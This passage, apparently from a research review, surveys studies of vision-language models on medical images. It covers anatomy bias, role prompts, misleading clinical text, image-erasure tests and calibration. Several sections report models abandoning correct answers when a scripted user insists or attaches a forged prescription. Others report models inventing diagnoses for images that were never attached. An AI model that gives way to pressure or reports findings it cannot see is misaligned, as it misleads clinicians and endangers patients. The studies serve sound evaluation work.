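| | Correct on typical images | Correct on atypical images | Textbook answer on atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
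| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% | 59% |

The models answered "5" in 74% of cases where a hand or foot had extra digits, and "2" in 96% of cases where the two kidneys had fused. GPT-5, the best model on atypical images, got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions. Larger models did little better on atypical images, with accuracy of 25% for the Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters and 26% for the one with 235 billion.

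MedGemma 4B scored 26 points higher than Gemma 3 4B on typical images but slightly lower on atypical ones, so the medical training seems to have strengthened the model's knowledge of normal anatomy without making it better at detecting exceptions. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each structure, not just count them, didn't help either. The number of boxes was right for 84% of typical images and 10% of atypical ones.

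These scores show how often a model gives the expected answer when the image contradicts it, but they don't translate directly into diagnostic accuracy because the questions concern anatomy, not disease. Most chest radiographs don't show a pneumothorax, so a model could make the same error when one is present.

### A medical role compared with a warning

Mayer and colleagues compared the neutral prompt with two others on eight of the models. Both alternatives began with "You are a medical expert". The first then added an instruction to ignore population biases, and the second added a warning that the image might show rare or non-standard anatomy.

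The first prompt did not improve accuracy on typical or atypical images. The second raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven models and lowered it by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. Both prompts gave the same role, so the gain must come from the warning. The first prompt doesn't test the role alone, because it also mentions biases. But the instruction about biases should have helped with rare anatomy if it had any effect, so the result gives little reason to expect the role alone to help.

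The researchers tried nine more prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three only reworded the request. Others told the model to think step by step, to answer first and explain afterwards, or to reconsider its first answer. The rest told it to use only what was visible, to describe the image before answering, or to reason in German in case that avoided patterns learned from English text. None of these prompts closed the gap between typical and atypical images. Showing the model two solved examples, one of each kind, didn't close it either.

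More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each ran with a low, medium and high reasoning budget, which for Gemini meant up to 1,024, 8,192 and 24,576 tokens. Gemini's accuracy on atypical images was 43%, 40% and 44%. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 43 to 44% on atypical images but rose from 79% to 85% on typical ones.

The models could also answer "Unsure". On average, they did so for 2.5% of the atypical images and 3.1% of the typical ones, so they were no more likely to express doubt about the atypical images, which they usually got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never answered "Unsure".

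The prompt had a much larger effect when it included a suggested answer. In another experiment, the prompt included a claim that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, the answer that would be correct if it did, and an instruction to answer differently only if there was direct visual evidence. The suggestion was correct for the atypical images but not the typical ones.

| Model | Atypical images: neutral prompt | With true suggestion | Typical images: neutral prompt | With false suggestion |
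|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The rise on atypical images is unsurprising because the prompt contained the right answer. The fall on typical images is more informative because it shows that a false sentence lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38 points on ordinary anatomy that they could otherwise interpret correctly.

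### How a clinical question shifts the threshold

Mayer and colleagues turned 70 of the images into two-option questions about clinical decisions. One pairs a pregnancy ultrasound with the question of whether a single neonatal resuscitation team is enough for the delivery. A single team is not enough if the scan shows twins or triplets.

The earlier pattern reversed. GPT-5 was right for 89% of the atypical images but only 23% of the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% and 43%, and Llama 4 Maverick 77% and 20%. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for the atypical images and wrong for the typical ones. They had not become better at recognising rare anatomy. Their averages across the two groups were 56%, 61% and 49%, not far from the 50% they would have scored by always choosing the cautious option. The researchers call this experiment preliminary because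 it is small and sensitive to how they worded the options.

Much the same happened when they asked ten models whether an image showed anything atypical. Most answered yes for the majority of both typical and atypical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 99 of the 100 atypical images but named the actual variant in only about a third of them. Some "typical" images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of the yes answers for them may have been correct. But the wording of the question seems to have greatly lowered the threshold for answering yes, even though the prompt assigned no role.

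### Evidence from text-only tests of medical roles

Researchers have isolated the effect of the role more cleanly in text-only tests. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave six language models multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They compared seven doctor roles with a neutral prompt and with irrelevant sentences such as "This is a sentence." On the two largest question sets, the roles changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

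The seniority of the medical role assigned in the prompt didn't matter much either. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 80.2% when told to act as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor. Qwen2.5-72B also did slightly better as a student (72.3% against 70.7%), while DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better as an expert (89.8% against 89.4%).

Liang and colleagues then looked for the units inside three Qwen2.5 models whose activity changed most when they added a role, and switched those units off. In the 32-billion-parameter model, switching off the "resident" units lowered accuracy by similar amounts for the resident (5.1 points), the medical student (6.0) and the Chinese doctor (4.6). If each role had its own way of reasoning, the loss should have fallen mainly on the resident. This evidence is weaker than the accuracy comparison, because the paper also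 reports a 46-point fall on the same exam in a preliminary check with the same share of units and the same number of layers, and does not explain the difference.

The researchers conclude that roles mainly change a model's writing style. A one-character answer has no style, so a role that changed only style would not affect it.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also tested models without images and found larger effects. The models had to reply with one letter: A if the patient should stay home, B for routine care or C for emergency care. The prompts differed only in the line "You are a [role]". The cases were 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or brief stroke-like attack, and 201 descriptions of routine complaints. All five models were medically tuned. Four were from the HuatuoGPT-o1 family, and the fifth was a version of MedGemma.

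Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points, but often lowered it by around 10 points on the routine cases. If the role had made the models better at judging patients, they should have improved on both sets.

A shift in the threshold for choosing emergency care explains the pattern more easily. Suppose a role changes 20 of every 100 answers from B (routine care) to C (emergency care), whatever the patient's condition. Accuracy rises by 20 points if all the patients need emergency care and falls by 20 if they all need routine care. The share of cases the models labelled as emergencies did rise under medical roles, by up to 21 points for the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT. The study didn't test family doctor or radiologist roles, so it can't show which way they would shift the answers.

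Describing the physician in the prompt as cautious or bold did not reliably set the model's threshold for labelling a case an emergency. The 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT labelled 72% of cases as emergencies when told to be a cautious emergency physician and 69% when told to be a bold one. The order was reversed for MedGemma, at 85% for the cautious physician and 87% for the bold one.

The roles also changed how often the most probable letter matched the letter the model wrote. On the routine cases, this agreement dropped by about 20 points in some smaller models. A researcher who added a role and used a single-token readout could therefore record different answers from those a user would see.

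Neither study settles whether roles reduce refusals. Chen cites earlier work in which personas caused refusals, so the effect could go either way.

### When the text contradicts the image

Clinical text can influence an answer far more than a role can, because it describes the patient. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (May 2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues tested whether models follow the text or the image when the two disagree. They used 1,000 chest radiographs, half normal and half with exactly one of five findings. Eight models had to say whether each radiograph was abnormal, answering yes or no.

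The researchers gave the models a patient's image and text together, then each alone. They also replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite label. In the table, an answer to one of these mismatched pairs counts as correct if it fits the part that was not replaced.

| Model | Image and text | Text only | Image only | Image with wrong text | Text with wrong image |
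|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

If a model used only the text, its answer in the wrong-text condition would match the image only when it misjudged the text. Its expected accuracy would be 1 minus its text-only accuracy, or 0.17 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 0.20 for Qwen2-VL and 0.22 for LLaVA. The measured values are almost identical to these, so the image had hardly any influence when it conflicted with the text. MedGemma followed the text somewhat less consistently, but its accuracy still fell from 0.76 to 0.28.

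Preferring the text is defensible, since the text alone led to more correct answers than the image alone. The dataset's labels come from radiology reports, and the paper describes the accompanying text as the patient's history in one place and as the report in another. If the text included the radiologist's findings, the prompt nearly contained the answer. A more serious problem is that adding the image did not improve the answers of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even when it agreed with the text, although both models could interpret the images better than chance.

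Telling the model to prioritize the image over the text, in a prompt that also framed it as an assistant, made no meaningful difference. Restrepo and colleagues also report the share of initially correct answers that became wrong with the misleading text, which was 62% for GPT-5. The accuracies in the table imply a share of at least 77%, so the accuracies are safer to rely on.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 wrote up to five invented earlier reports for each patient, on the brain, abdomen, chest, wrist and knee. The reports were all normal if the current radiograph was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. With five reports, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. The two strongest models mostly disregarded the earlier reports, but not incorrect text presented as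 a description of the current radiograph.

### A forged prescription after the answer

Misleading text can also come after the model has answered. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues asked four open models 400 yes-or-no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. The models replied with "Yes" or "No" and one sentence of reasoning. If the answer was right, a scripted user insisted on the opposite until the model changed its answer or ten turns had passed.

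In half of the 19,200 conversations, the user only argued. In the other half, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription whose diagnosis field gave the wrong answer, "YES" or "NO". The forgery was crude, with placeholder names for the doctor and patient. The original scan stayed in the conversation throughout.

In the study's main setting, the models abandoned 5,195 of 6,488 correct answers, or 80%. The rate ranged from 54% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Across all settings, about two thirds of the changes came at the first objection. Arguing was often enough, and the prescription did not always make matters worse:

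- When the user insisted without citing any authority, the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 46% to 90%.
- When the user cited radiologists, it lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51%.

The second result could mean that the prescription made Qwen3-VL-8B check the scan again. The cases where its first answer was wrong support this. The user argued for that wrong answer, yet the model switched to the right one in 47% of cases without the prescription and 70% with it. If the prescription had only made it less likely to change its answers, the model would have kept its wrong answers too.

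In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the forged prescription as evidence and gave the right answer, but in 40% of these it later abandoned that answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer in response to the prescription 715 times, and in 116 of those replies it rejected the document but still adopted its diagnosis. With a one-character format, those replies would have shown only the new answer.

Every prompt in the study told the model that it was a radiologist and must not decline. Only 162 of the 19,200 conversations contained a reply without a yes or no, but the ban on declining could explain that without the role. MedGemma-4B changed nearly all its correct answers despite being given the role. Because the study had no comparison prompt without the role, the role's effect is unknown.

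Ahmed and colleagues also tested a second version of the prompt, which disclosed that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect a real patient. This disclosure changed how often models abandoned correct answers, but not always in the same direction. When the user cited radiologists but attached no document, the share of correct answers abandoned by Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 78% to 47%. When the user insisted and attached the prescription, the share for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 89% to 99.6%. All four models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

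## Whether the answer depends on the image

Misleading text can make a model give an answer that contradicts the image. A model can also answer correctly without relying on the image, which is harder to notice. Suppose a colonoscopy image contains a polyp and a model prints 1, the correct answer. The model may have recognised the polyp, but option bias or a tendency to report polyps in every colonoscopy image would produce the same output. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone doesn't show which of these happened.

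A test therefore has to change the image, keep the question the same and compare the answers. This table shows how five imaginary models would respond to "Is there a polyp in this image?"

| How the model answers | Original, with a polyp | Blank image | Another patient's image, no polyp | Polyp erased | Same-sized area erased elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the polyp | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
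| Always yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes to any colonoscopy image | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes if an instrument is visible | Yes | No | No, if no instrument is visible | Yes | Yes |
| Yes unless the image looks edited | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All five models answer correctly on the original image. The last two columns together distinguish the model that looks for the polyp from the other four, but no single change to the image does.

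### Early tests with question pairs and rationales

An older approach was to change the question instead of the image. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a benchmark of 6,303 medical images. ProbMed pairs a question about something the image shows with one about something it doesn't, such as a randomly chosen false finding. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always answers "yes" gets no credit.

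GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the single questions correctly but got both answers right in only 55.6% of pairs. Most of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 76.3% of the time and makes unrelated errors would get both answers right 58% of the time (0.763²). The comparison with chance is more informative. GPT-4o scored 97% on the type of scan but 29% on findings, where random choice would have scored 36%. A model can score below chance on such pairs if it tends to give both questions the same answer.

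ProbMed is limited because it does not vary the image. A model may correctly reject a false finding without checking the image, because the finding is unlikely in that organ.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, examined the explanations behind correct choices. In October 2023 and March 2024 they gave GPT-4V 207 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant knowledge and reason step by step. It answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material.

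Physicians found a flaw in the explanations for 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct choices, most often in the image description (27.2%). In one case, GPT-4V counted three CT images where there were two. Such a mistake may not affect the diagnosis. Two physicians who judged the same image descriptions also agreed only moderately, and the written explanation may differ from how the model reached its choice. Still, a reader who saw only a one-character answer would not have seen any of these flaws.

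### What a score without the image can show

The simplest change to the image is to leave it out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark they calculated a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

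Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 was right 43.9% of the time without images and 65.5% with them. The ratio of the two, called the mirage score, is 0.67.

The mirage score exaggerates how little the models depend on the image, because it includes lucky guesses. Random choice among five options is right 20% of the time, so a model that matched GPT-5.1's 65.5% accuracy with the image but could only guess without it would still score 0.20 / 0.655 = 0.31. The problem is worse on yes-or-no questions, where a model with 70% accuracy with the image would score 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 if it could only guess without it. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies gives 23.9 / 45.5 = 0.53, so without the image it still had about half of its advantage over guessing.

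Clues in the wording can explain much of this. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own questions means the model was not zero-shot, but its score shows how much the text of the questions and options helps in finding the answers.

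Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A test that asks for a guess, like the one in *JMed48k*, may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text.

The researchers also propose a filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter is a likely reason, because it keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. A model that gave the same answers with the image as without it would score 0. The researchers accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing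 the models that went into the filter.

Accuracy without the image also depends on a model's default answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested models with random noise or a photograph in place of the radiograph. Whenever Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered a question about a finding, they answered "No". In one part of the question set, "No" was the right answer to 750 of 1,400 questions, so always answering "No" would score 54%. That score could be mistaken for partial success, even though the models had stopped reporting findings.

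### Swapped and covered radiographs

The first version of that study, from June 2026, tested nine systems on 2,575 yes-or-no questions. Six were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was the trained classifier described in the first section, which received only the image. The best VLM, Gemma-4-26B, led the text-only version of MedGemma 27B by just 5.7 percentage points on the questions both answered. GPT-5 led the same text-only model by about three points.

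A revised version of the audit, which covers eight systems and omits GPT-5, shows how a model with no image could do so well. MedGemma 27B answered "Yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on one part of the question set, where every finding was present. But on the 1,400 questions that included both present and absent findings, its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, no better than chance.

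Its overall accuracy in the revised version was 55.3%, compared with 68.8% for Gemma-4-26B. On questions that require the radiograph, Gemma-4-26B led by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy. The gap of 5.7 points therefore reflects how well a tendency to answer "Yes" suited the questions more than how little Gemma-4-26B used the images.

The first version also reports that three of the nine systems ignored the image. Two were the language models that never received one. The third, LLaVA-Med-7B, received the radiographs but answered "Yes" to nearly every question.

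To test the other systems, the researchers swapped each radiograph for another patient's. When both had the same label for the finding, GPT-5 kept 75% of its correct answers. This is hard to interpret, because the right answer had not changed. The revised version adds swaps to a radiograph with the opposite label and compares the two:

swap score = share of correct answers changed by an opposite-label swap − share changed by a same-label swap

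On CheXpert, a second set of radiographs, the systems that used the image changed 50 to 69% of their correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, and their swap scores were 26 to 52 percentage points. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 9% and had a score of about 1 point, so its answers hardly depended on the finding. An unchanged answer may also be an ordinary mistake about the replacement radiograph, so the models didn't necessarily ignore the image every time their answer stayed the same.

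The test mentioned in the previous section used a black rectangle to cover the region that a radiologist had marked. This changed 18 to 34% of the three VLMs' correct answers. Covering an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirrored position on the other side of the chest, changed 10 to 15%. The difference, 4 to 20 percentage points depending on the model, is better evidence that the marked region mattered than the first result alone. For lung opacity, covering the marked region changed almost no answers.

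Covering a region is a weak test, though, because evidence may remain outside the covered area. When two radiologists read 100 of the same radiographs with the region covered, one changed 38% of previously correct answers and the other 13%, while the three VLMs changed 21 to 28%. The VLMs were still much less accurate on a balanced set of 200 unaltered radiographs, scoring 50 to 73% compared with the radiologists' 86% and 82%.

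A high answer probability did not indicate that the model had relied on the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B gave an average probability of 0.82 to correct answers that changed when the region was covered, and 0.94 to those that did not. The other two VLMs showed smaller differences in the same direction.

### Erasing the lesion

A swap changes the whole image, and a black rectangle is unusual in a radiograph. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues reported a more precise test in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026). They took 219 colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT images in which experts had outlined a lesion. They replaced each lesion using an inpainting program, which fills a gap with plausible texture. As a control, they used the same program to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving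 the lesion intact.

The researchers asked the same yes-or-no question about each version. The models could enlarge a region or adjust the contrast before they answered, and they could also refer the case or request a better image. The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control-edited images denied

A model denies a lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case as undecidable. MedScope-4B, a model the researchers trained themselves, denied 198 of the 219 erased lesions and 32 of the 219 intact ones after the control edit:

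ESG = 198/219 − 32/219 = 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758

A model that always gives the same answer has an ESG of 0. So does a model that reports no lesion whenever it detects editing, because both versions contain an edit.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Finding reported on erased images | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
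| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
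| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| Always "present" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The nine commercial models were right on 83 to 89% of the lesion images but still reported the finding on 41 to 62% of the images when the lesion was no longer in them. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a point of each other on the lesion images, so accuracy on those images would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

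A low rate of reporting erased lesions is not enough by itself either. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 5.5% of the erased lesions, but it was right about only 14.4% of the lesion images, and its ESG was 0.146.

The results were worst on chest X-rays. Based on 41 lesions, Gemini 4 Argon had an ESG of 0.20, GPT-6 Astra 0.15 and Claude Opus 5.5 −0.05. In colonoscopy, their ESGs were 0.69, 0.40 and 0.57 respectively.

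The wording of the question also affected the answers. The nine models reported an average of 27% of erased polyps when the question named a polyp and 52% when it asked about an abnormality in general. Some answers to the general question may have been correct, because the image could still contain another abnormality. But across all imaging types, the models still reported 38 to 54% of erased lesions when the question named the finding.

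Changing the prompt or settings did not stop the models from reporting erased lesions. On 150 of the cases, the researchers warned the models that the question might name an absent finding, showed them four solved cases, set reasoning or image resolution to the maximum, or used a short prompt that offered no tools. Across these conditions and the standard prompt, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported between 37% and 66% of the erased lesions.

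### What physicians saw in the erased images

A model that reports the finding in an erased image is wrong only if the erasure removed it. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read a sample of the images for Gurram and colleagues without knowing which were edited. They judged 20 of the 36 erased images free of the finding and still saw it in the other 16. The nine commercial models reported the finding on 43% of the 20 images judged free of it (95% confidence interval 32 to 56%) and on 65% of the other 16.

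This supports the main result, but it is based on 20 images and one specialist per imaging type. More radiologists are still reading the images. In an earlier round, two trainee physicians read 32 erased images. Neither saw the finding in 10 of them, and the models reported it 26% of the time on those 10.

The specialists reported no lesion for 20 of 36 erased lesions and for 3 of 36 lesions in unedited images. If the unedited images replaced the control edits, the specialists' ESG would be 20/36 − 3/36 = 0.47, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's in the full test. An ESG of 1 is therefore not a realistic target with erasures of this quality. The commercial models failed most clearly on the images in which a specialist agreed that no lesion remained visible.

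MedScope-4B reported the finding on only 1 of the 20 accepted images. But it also reported the finding on only 3 of the 16 images in which a specialist still saw it, so part of its high ESG may come from missing what remained of a lesion.

### Training a model on erased images

Gurram and colleagues made MedScope-4B by training the open model Qwen3.5-4B, first on 16,000 images, including originals, erasures, control edits and lesion-free images, and then in two further stages. After training, the model reported the finding on 10% of the erased images, down from 42%, and was right about 85% of the lesion images, up from 76%. Versions that went through only the first stage had an average ESG of 0.74 when their training data included the edited images and 0.28 when it didn't.

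The control edit suggests that MedScope-4B learned to recognise the missing lesion rather than the editing, and an experiment with a first-stage version supports this. That version denied 87% of lesions when the researchers had erased them completely, 20% when they had erased half, and 7% when they had pasted the lesion back into the erased image. Some sensitivity to unfamiliar editing tools remained.

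The gain did not carry over well to new data. On 316 cases from four datasets not used in training, MedScope-4B reported only 8% of lesions after they had been erased from the image, compared with 32 to 42% for the three commercial models tested. But it was right about only 48% of the images that did show lesions, compared with 74% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon's ESG was also slightly higher, at 0.435 against 0.393 for MedScope-4B.

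MedScope-4B did worst on pneumothorax. It answered "absent" for all 48 pneumothorax images in that set and for another 100 from SIIM-ACR, the dataset used in the pneumothorax study described earlier. In the first stage of its training, only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples were questions about pneumothorax, and 80% of those had the answer "absent".

In a stricter test, the researchers used 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without. For these pairs, the natural ESG is the share of polyp-free frames denied minus the share of polyp frames denied. "Polyp frames not denied" in the table includes a few requests for a better image.

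| Model | Polyp frames not denied | Polyp-free frames denied | Natural ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 39% | 85% | 0.243 |
| MedScope-4B | 38% | 86% | 0.243 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 68% | 0.320 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 74% | 0.447 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68% | 79% | 0.466 |
| MedScope-4B-N | 64% | 89% | 0.534 |

Training on images with the lesions erased did not improve MedScope-4B's answers on these frames. The researchers suggest that such images may teach a model not to base its answer on the lesion's surroundings, but they provide no new examples of lesions.

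After seeing this result, they trained MedScope-4B-N, which also learned from unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays. On 116 pairs from a hospital not used in training, its natural ESG was 0.612, against 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon, a difference that could be due to chance. On the four new datasets, it was right about more lesion images (61%) than MedScope-4B, but it also more often reported lesions that had been erased (22%).

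### Diagnoses with no image attached

The erasure study also included 183 questions in which a plain grey image replaced the original. All nine commercial models asked for a better image every time, and none reported a finding. Other researchers have found that models readily diagnose diseases when the prompt refers to an image but none is attached.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark prompts, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times per kind. It named diseases,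 including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a description of the patient can determine a model's invented diagnosis. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis in a fixed set of fields. With no patient description, Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a diagnosis. When the user claimed to be a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. Changing "mole" to "lesion" reduced this to zero.

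GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every patient description. When asked about a chest X-ray that was missing, it named pneumothorax in 54% of replies if the patient was described as a 32-year-old white man, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% if he was described as a 32-year-old Black man. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave any diagnosis. Some of the differences between patients match real differences in how common the diseases are, and Vohra could not separate the effect of those real differences from bias.

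In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its explanation that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field. Software that reads only that field would record a diagnosis.

Several differences could explain why models invented findings in these tests but not on grey images:

- **The input.** A grey image gives the model visual tokens that contradict the question. With no image, the model has only text that presupposes one. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training rewards correct answers even when a model gets them from the text alone.
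- **The question.** "Is there a polyp?" allows a simple "no", while a request for a final diagnosis assumes that there is something to diagnose. Vohra's descriptions of the patient also suggested particular diseases.
- **The instructions.** The prompt in the erasure study told models to report only visible findings and let them ask for a better image. Vohra's prompt stated that an image was attached.

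No study has varied these factors one at a time. The option to ask for a better image can't be the whole explanation, because Vohra's format allowed an empty diagnosis field and Asadi and colleagues did not restrict the reply. In the chest radiograph audit, three models rejected noise and photographs even though the prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No".

Not every model rejects blank images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten models with blank images and wrong scans, and the models gave unsupported answers to 45 to 88% of them. Training the models to decline reduced this to 3 to 18% and eliminated answers to blank images, but the models then also declined some valid images. Most of the remaining errors were on wrong images of the right kind. Similarly, the commercial models in the erasure study rejected every grey image but still reported 42 to 57% of the erased lesions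 in the same 183 cases.

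## Whether recalibration, reasoning or a chance to decline helps

A model can miss a lesion because it failed to detect the lesion, or because a bias toward one answer option outweighed what it detected. Users who cannot retrain the model can still correct its probabilities, let it reason before it answers, or have it pass doubtful images to a doctor.

### Dividing out the bias

The standard correction comes from text classification. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) gave a language model two labelled film reviews and then "N/A" in place of a third. The model rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, although a review with no content should score 50%. The method, called contextual calibration, treats that excess as bias. According to *RBCorr* (2026), it amounts to dividing each option's probability by its average probability on content-free inputs:

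corrected probability of an option = (p / p₀) / sum of (p / p₀) over all options

Here p is the option's probability for the real input and p₀ its probability for the content-free one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 for a radiograph and 0.80 for a blank image:

- For "yes", p / p₀ = 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875.
- For "no", p / p₀ = 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.
- The corrected probability of "yes" is 0.875 / (0.875 + 1.5) = 0.37.

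The answer changes to "no", because "yes" was less probable for the radiograph than for the blank image.

With two options, the division is the same as subtracting the log-odds of the blank image from those of the radiograph (0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54). The model now answers "yes" only when its original probability of "yes" is above 0.80, rather than 0.50. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of text classification, shows that several published corrections work this way. They differ only in what they use to set the new cut-off, such as "N/A" inputs, random words from the same subject area or the batch average.

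Moving the cut-off changes the printed answers but not the order of the images, so the AUROC stays the same. The hundred invented cases from the first section show the effect:

| "Yes" if the probability is above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

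The highest cut-off gives the best accuracy but misses more than half of the pneumothoraces. A correction of this kind could therefore help a great deal where a model ranks cases well and answers badly, as Qwen3.8-27B did on MRI sequences. It could do nothing for lung nodules on CT, which the same model ranked no better than chance. (If researchers pool several findings into one ranking, the AUROC can change, because each finding gets its own correction.)

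### Why a blank image is not neutral

Even in text, an empty input can introduce bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks where a model judges whether one text follows from another. When both texts were "N/A", the model leaned towards "yes", probably because they were identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead builds its content-free text from random words in the unlabelled test data and averages over several such texts.

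Images have no obvious equivalent of "N/A". In the revised audit from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of questions about findings when given no image and to none of them when given noise. The estimated bias would therefore depend on which blank input the researcher chose. When given a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B answered many of the questions with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

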